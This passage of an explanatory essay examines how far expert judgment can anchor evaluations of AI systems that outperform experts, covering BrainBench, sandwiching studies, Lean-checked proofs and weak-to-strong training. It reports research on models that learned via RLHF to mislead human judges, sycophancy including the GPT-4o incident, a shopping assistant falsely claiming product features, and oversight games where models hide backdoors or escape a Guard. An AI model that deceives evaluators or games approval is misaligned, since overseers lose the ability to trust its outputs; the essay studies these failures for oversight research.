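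The models still rank above the second expert if the two experts' mistakes are unrelated. In that case, both experts would get the same item wrong about 13% of the time. If that happened more than 16% of the time, the second expert would rank above the models.

It is a fair approximation to treat people's mistakes as unrelated to models' mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that the correlation between how hard items were for people and how hard they were for a model was only 0.15 on average. The correlation between one model and another was 0.75, so a second language model would be a poor replacement for the experts.

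If the experts' mistakes were also unrelated to each other, a majority vote of 11 experts would be right 82% of the time, about as often as the models. But some results surprise most of a field, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes.

All of these models are now old, and some had just 7 billion parameters. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so a model can apparently learn the useful patterns without reading as a scientist would. Models did not beat experts in every comparison in 2024. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts by GPT-4 and 119 experts of the findings of a large behavioural study. The forecasts were about equally accurate, with correlations with the measured effects of 0.89 for GPT-4 and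 0.87 for the experts.

Neither BrainBench study shows how much wider the gap in neuroscience would be with today's models. In mathematics, AI systems have clearly improved. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts that include claimed solutions to hundreds of open questions, meaning questions that no expert is known to have answered.

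### Checking an answer and producing one

The calculation for BrainBench assumes that the experts are as accurate at grading the task as they are at doing it. But people can often check an answer they couldn't have produced. For example, confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is much quicker than finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trial and error.

Suppose mathematicians can solve only a tenth of a set of problems themselves, but correctly judge 95% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. If a system is right 81.4% of the time, using their judgments as the anchor would give an estimate of 78%, which is close enough for many purposes. Experts can therefore remain useful after a system surpasses them, if they can still check its work.

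Checking an answer is easier than producing one only when the answer comes with something to check. A proof, for example, is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to verify it. The neuroscientists in BrainBench were also checking, in a sense, since they read two finished abstracts, but nothing in either text could settle what the experiment had found.

Readers can misjudge even a proof. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first believed the model's attempt at the second problem was probably correct. It changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the attempt. Without the organisers' solutions, OpenAI might have taken longer to change its mind.

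Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes how such mistakes escape notice. A model may cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make its crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. People had trouble checking long proofs before AI wrote them. After years of work, referees could not certify all of Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the most efficient way to pack spheres. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how this led Hales to look for a way to check it by computer.

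Hard problems also require more accurate reviewers, because more of the attempted proofs are wrong. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and solves 350. Reviewers who catch 99% of wrong proofs would still pass about 37 of the other 3,650, so nearly one in ten of the proofs they approved would be wrong. If the model had solved 3,500, the same reviewers would have passed about five wrong proofs.

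### People judging a model that is usually right

In 2021 Cotra proposed "sandwiching", a way to measure how well people check a system that knows more than they do. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between the participants' and the experts'. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only assess the outcome. The participants stand in for experts working with a stronger system.

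Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, with an answer key in place of the experts. People answered exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read, while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. They scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did on their own. The experiment was small, with five people for each task. The researchers left out one person from each group who, without help, had beaten the model's best result.

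Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model on the exam questions were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

People can score higher than they would alone, and higher than the model, by keeping the answers they think they know and accepting the model's answers on the rest, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose people think they know 40% of the answers and are right about 90% of those, while the model is right on 65% of all questions. If they guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 51%. If they accepted the model's answers instead, they would score 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 75%, ten points above the model. With a model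 that is right 95% of the time, they would score 93%, two points below what they would get by always accepting its answer.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two options, and the model chose the right one for three quarters of the questions.

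In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, for a median of about seven minutes per question. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, which was still below the model's 75%. Half had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group did no better overall, but it was right more often on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

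Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them picked the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had misclicked, broken a rule, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, the participant caught the model in a contradiction or put the right answer together from what it told them.

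These people accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and failed to reject 62.5% of its wrong ones. If their judgments served as the expert anchor, a corrected estimate would settle at 0.82 × 0.75 + 0.625 × 0.25, or about 77%, which is close to the true 75% only by luck. If the same acceptance rates held for other systems, one that was right half the time would get 72%, and one that was right 95% of the time would get 81%, so a 45-point difference in accuracy would shrink to about 9 points.

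BrainBench's experts chose without knowing the model's answer, and an anchor made from their choices would underrate the model. People who have seen a confident answer can overrate it, approving mistakes they would not have made themselves.

The second experiment gave people a better chance, with Recchia and colleagues hiring 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's list of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The list may have been poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

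After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, where a correct answer earned a $15 bonus. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs. A long answer contains many true statements, and finding support for any of them can make the conclusion look sounder than it is.

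Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that withholding the answer helps, but an evaluator could easily test this by having some experts work on a question before they see the system's answer. Withholding the answer would not protect experts who could already guess what a system they trust would say.

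In the version published the next year, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn that their results cover only these simple methods and "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". The participants were not specialists, and both models are long out of date. Specialists would start with more knowledge, but a system that surpassed them could leave them in a position similar to the participants'.

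### How oversight changes as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how an overseer's chances of success depend on the gap in capability between it and the system it oversees. Language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading it. In Backdoor Code, for example, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis.

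They gave each model a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins one game in 11. The researchers then related these ratings to the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, as a rough measure of general ability. This allowed them to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 points stronger in general ability:

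| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer through conversation | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side of an argument | 51.7% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. All four figures assume that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, three steps all succeed only 51% of the time.

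The slopes of the fitted lines give more reason for optimism than the success rates. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards won more often, while more capable Houdinis did little better than weaker ones. In a game with this property, oversight would succeed more often as both sides improved.

Recchia and colleagues point out that the Debate result may be flawed because the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so better judges may simply have known more of the answers. That would not help with a question beyond the judge's knowledge. They also cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who found that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems they can solve themselves, so even being able to produce an answer doesn't guarantee being able to check one.

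All the players were models that the researchers had told to act as adversaries, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a human expert would fail. They do show that the chance of success can depend heavily on the task as well as on the size of the gap.

### Machine-checked proofs as an anchor

People can get lost in the steps of a mathematical proof, but a computer can check those steps for them. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. The result doesn't depend on whether any expert finds the argument convincing or can even follow it.

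In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic said that, with help from its model Claude, he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. He supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too much for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

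The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Errors are more plausibly independent among separately written programs than among experts who learned from the same teachers and textbooks.

A proof takes longer to verify when only people check it. In October OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists were holding back the 1,147-page proof until they were convinced it was correct.

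The manuscripts OpenAI published earlier that month include both kinds. The company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Around 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without Lean code could contain errors.

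A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two took from the first. OpenAI also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

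Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the few hundred results that have no Lean proof. Specialists can check only a limited number of these. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

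Experts may also reject correct proofs for being badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about at least one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination".

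If an expert and a judge both rejected a correct proof for this reason, an anchor would not reveal the mistake, but a Lean proof of the same result would.

### What people still have to judge

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, someone could prove in Lean that every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square. This is true only because no such number exists. In a long formal statement, a condition that nothing satisfies can be much harder to spot.

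People therefore have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the original question. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. The Riemann Hypothesis takes one sentence to state, but the Lean proof ran to 17 million lines. However, an expert who misreads a definition can approve the wrong theorem, so this check still partly relies on the assumption E = T.

The Xena blog warns that readers should run several tests before they trust Lean code written by an AI system, and adds that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release. It also mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, a type of flaw that can cause Lean to accept a false proof.

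Even a valid formal proof may not show that the paper published with it is correct. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. An evaluator could count this as a success when checking whether the theorem is true, but not when checking whether the written argument is right.

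Some mathematicians object to letting the kernel decide at all. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work. They made the same argument with Alan Perlis in 1979. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a milder position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't convinced himself of them.

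Whether this matters depends on the target, T. If T is whether the theorem is true, a kernel-checked proof of the right statement is better evidence than a panel's approval. If T is whether the result helps mathematicians understand something, the kernel can't check that, and human judgement is again the only source of labels.

Formal checking is also limited to claims that someone can state formally. No proof can establish which result a neuroscience experiment produced.

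The manuscripts with Lean proofs are a poor anchor for those without. An anchor has to be a random sample, and the proofs that OpenAI managed to formalise may have been simpler or sounder than the rest. They could show how often experts reject correct results, but not how often experts approve wrong ones, because a false theorem doesn't get a valid Lean proof.

OpenAI or an outside group could instead pick 100 of the unformalised manuscripts at random and try to turn each argument into a Lean proof. Suppose 70 attempts succeed, 10 uncover a gap that nobody can repair, and 20 remain unfinished. Between 70% and 90% of the sampled manuscripts would then have a sound argument, and the range for all the unformalised manuscripts would be somewhat wider because of sampling error. Finishing the remaining 20 proofs would narrow the range with certainty, but asking more experts for their opinion of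 those manuscripts wouldn't.

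## What training on expert approval does to expert error

Developers use human verdicts to train AI systems as well as to evaluate them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a system's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. Training then makes the system more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model does the scoring because people can't read every answer the system produces during training.

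An evaluation averages over all of a system's answers, so a few mistaken approvals shift the result by a few points. Training makes each approved answer more common, including those that experts approve by mistake. An error rate tolerable in an evaluation may therefore be too high for a reward.

### Selecting the answers that experts approve

Suppose a system produces many candidate answers to hard questions and 10% of them are correct. Experts approve 90% of the correct candidates and 5% of the wrong ones. They approve 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5% of all candidates, so an estimate based on their labels is only 3.5 points too high. But the share of approved answers that are correct is

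$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 67\%$$

and a third of what the experts approve is wrong. If the questions are harder and only 1% of candidates are correct, the same experts overstate the average by less than five points, and only 15% of the answers they approve are correct. A longer search doesn't help. A system that tries 50 candidates will find at least one that the experts approve about 95% of the time, but an approved answer will still be wrong 85% of the time.

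Training produces this selection gradually. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

$$\text{new frequency of an answer} \propto \text{old frequency} \times e^{\beta r}$$

Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pursues reward. If r is 1 for answers that experts approve and 0 for the rest, training makes each approved answer $e^\beta$ times as common relative to the others. For the system that starts with 10% correct answers, this gives:

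| Factor favouring approved answers | Answers experts approve | Correct answers | Share of wrong answers that experts approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 13.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 34% |
| 100 | 94% | 63% | 84% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% | 100% |

In this example, training raises accuracy from 10% to 67%, but it also widens the gap between approval and accuracy from 3.5 points to 33. The gap grows even though the experts are no worse at their job, because training has made the wrong answers that fool them common and the ones they would catch rare.

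This also invalidates corrections based on error rates measured before training. For the system in the second row, the earlier formula would give (0.61 − 0.05)/0.85 = 66%, but the true figure is 41%. For the last row it would give 112%, which is impossible, so an evaluator could at least see that something was wrong.

The table assumes that the experts always approve particular wrong answers. If their mistakes are instead random lapses at the same error rates, a reward model trained on enough labels learns the average verdict on each kind of answer, which is 0.9 for correct answers and 0.05 for wrong ones. Strong training then favours the correct answers. When $e^\beta$ is 10,000, the system ends up 99.6% correct with random lapses, compared with 67% with fixed mistakes.

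### What fresh labels can repair

The reward model also makes mistakes, and training selects for those too. Suppose that after training, the reward model approves 95% of a system's answers, experts would approve 80%, and 55% are correct. If the reward model closely matched the experts before training, correcting with expert labels from that time would leave the estimate at 95%. A fresh random anchor, drawn from the trained system's answers, would show that the reward model overestimates expert approval by 15 points, and would bring the corrected estimate down to 80%.

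The other 25 points are the experts' own error, so they don't show up in E − J. A developer might also retrain the reward model on the fresh labels and continue training. This removes the incentive to give answers that the reward model scores highly but experts would reject, but it gives the system a more accurate signal of what experts approve, including the wrong answers they approve.

### Answers that became more convincing

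*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, then asked people to judge answers to 250 questions per task without telling them whether each answer came from before or after training.

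The reading experiments used two rewards. One came from votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other imitated how people had judged similar arguments without a time limit. For programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had usually judged programs by running a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
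|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments without a time limit | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers barely became more correct, if at all. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the experiment where approval rose by 9.4. An evaluator who compared the model before and after training, using these judges' verdicts as an anchor, would have converged on a false improvement of 9.4 points.

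People found the trained reading model's made-up statistics and quotations more persuasive than the untrained model's, and its output contained fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. One of its faulty programs passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the mistake easier to find. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

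Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Accuracy improved, and people's mistaken approvals rose much less. This is good evidence that the flaw is in the reward, since the same training method worked when the reward was right.

The experiment does not show how much a longer review would have helped. People had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, while the answer key for the reading task came from people without time limits. So the result fits the view that the main limit on oversight is expert time. But one of the rewards for the reading task was based on unhurried judgments, and mistaken approvals rose just as much under that reward. The reward model may have imitated those judgments badly, or the people who made them may have been persuaded too.

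### Ratings given before the outcome

Another way to improve a reward is to collect ratings after people can see what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from customers simulated by a larger language model. Each customer asked about three products, chose one or none, and rated the assistant. The researchers separately scored each choice as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on the price.

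When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the average purchase score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the products had 8K resolution, when neither did.

In a second version, the customer learned something about the purchase before giving a rating, and both satisfaction and purchase scores rose. The assistant could still raise a customer's hopes, but it could not change the product itself. Liang and colleagues report that an online study with real people also favoured assistants trained this way.

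The improvement comes from using information that the system can't influence to bring E closer to T, as patients' pain did for the knee X-rays. This is harder to do when outcomes take years to appear or when nobody knows enough to simulate them.

In a later study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what one of the models trained on immediate ratings had learned. They asked it about a product's features under three conditions and counted how often it claimed the product had the feature the customer wanted.

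| What the model had been told about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model treated as true. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about the products. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues feared from a reporter that learns to predict people's beliefs. The model had only 8 billion parameters and its raters were simulated, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current commercial assistants make such claims.

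### When people prefer agreement

A common systematic error is to prefer answers that agree with the user, which leads to behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues study replies that either agree with or correct a false belief the user has stated. They prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing replies receive a larger average weight $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. When training is gentle, this means that agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have the higher average reward, and not otherwise.

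The proof already assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model that learns it perfectly, so collecting more ratings doesn't help. The preference for agreement is in the ratings themselves. The exception is a model that almost never agrees with a false belief before training, because it produces hardly any agreeing replies to select.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added remarks that suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

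They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where agreement scored higher, and less likely to on the rest. Selecting replies by the same reward can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority, and an average over all questions could hide the harm.

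Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote a message also rates the reply, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. They didn't test this, but many chatbots collect ratings this way.

OpenAI had a problem with such ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had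 "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

Trials of this kind use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure, so this one probably shared the errors of the new reward. Even a statistically perfect estimate of user approval would have supported the launch. The testers' impressions were separate evidence, but they are easy to overrate in hindsight because nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it is impossible to say how much the user ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

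Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested the method. To use it, a developer must reliably detect agreement and know which beliefs are false. Knowing which beliefs are false is easy for trivia questions, but the original problem returns on questions where experts may be wrong.

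### Students that outperform their labellers

The evidence so far suggests that a system trained on flawed labels will learn the flaws, but can also learn to outperform the people or models that supplied the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels.

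They report the share of the gap that the student closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Suppose a supervisor is right 60% of the time, and a strong model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels. The strong model has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, strong models recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but close to none of it with the weakest supervisors.

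The results were worst for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is what a reward model does. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task matters most for RLHF, so the study is less reassuring about training on approval than its headline result suggests.

### Which mistakes a student learns

A model can easily become more accurate than its labeller when the labeller's mistakes are random. Suppose a labeller mislabels one answer in five at random. Then 80% of the correct answers have the right label, and nothing about an answer reveals whether its label is a mistake. A model trained to match the labels does best by calling every correct answer correct, so it can be right about all of these answers even though only 80% of their labels were right.

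The student can learn the experts' systematic mistakes. Suppose the doctors who trained before a guideline changed wrongly label 5% of ordinary answers and 70% of answers about the new guideline, which make up a tenth of the total. Their labels are right 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5% of the time. A student that learns the most common verdict for each kind of answer will be right on every ordinary answer and wrong on every answer about the guideline, so its accuracy will be 90%.

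The student is more accurate overall than the doctors who labelled its training data, but it always gets the guideline wrong, whereas they got it right 30% of the time. Testing the student against fresh labels from the same doctors would not reveal this, because it would match 92.5% of them, while a flawless system would match only 88.5%.

The study of names in news articles found the same contrast between experts' mistakes and random ones. Burns and colleagues report similar results from early experiments, in which students generalised better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

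A student can also do better than its labeller because it already knows something about the task. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) distinguishes between correcting wrong labels and generalizing from the labels to examples they cover poorly. In both cases, the student connects examples through similarities that the labeller missed or could not use.

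Larger students in the Burns experiments copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging, but the researchers warn that it may not carry over to human supervisors. A strong model's training text is full of human judgements and mistakes, but its training rarely requires it to learn how a much smaller model errs, so it may imitate a person more easily.

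More training on a weak supervisor's labels can make the student worse. With unlimited labels, a student that simply fits them would reproduce the supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap. In practice, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also advises against training too long on weak labels. It finds that the student's success depends on how well the supervisor generalises and how well the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy.

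The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Anyone can measure this disagreement without knowing the truth, but a student that had learned a different mistake would also disagree with its teacher. The result is therefore useful only if there is some other reason to believe the assumptions.

### Relying on what the model already knows

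If a strong model can already answer correctly, developers might need only a way to elicit its answers, not labels to teach it. Burns and colleagues tried a method that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases its answers agreed more with the truth than with the labels it had trained on.

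The strong model's confidence is useful only if its own view is right. On some tasks the method had little effect or made results worse, including when the supervisor was nearly as capable as the strong model. On chatbot preferences, the strong model did best when it was first trained further without labels, but it still did much worse than it could with correct labels.

The researchers also tried prompting the models without training them on the task. Most did poorly, but the largest did much better. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, they did about as well on many tasks as models trained on correct labels. They did worse with five examples labelled by a weak supervisor, so even a few wrong labels mattered.

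The researchers checked all these methods against the right answers many times while developing them, though they kept their largest model and about half the language tasks aside for a final test. That check would be missing in the cases of most concern. On language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy was highest recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but a developer who has only flawed labels can't identify that point.

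Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it directly. The fact that models already write well may therefore not be evidence that skill learned on checkable tasks spreads to other tasks.

The weak-to-strong experiments on chatbot preferences also didn't test the harm from selection. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate the student was as a reward model but didn't train another system against it. Suppose a student closes half the gap between the experts in the first example and a perfect judge, so that it approves 95% of correct answers and 2.5% of wrong ones. If 1% of candidate answers are correct, the share of approved answers that are correct rises from 15% to 28%. For that share to reach 90%, a judge that approved 95% of correct answers could approve only about one in every thousand wrong answers.
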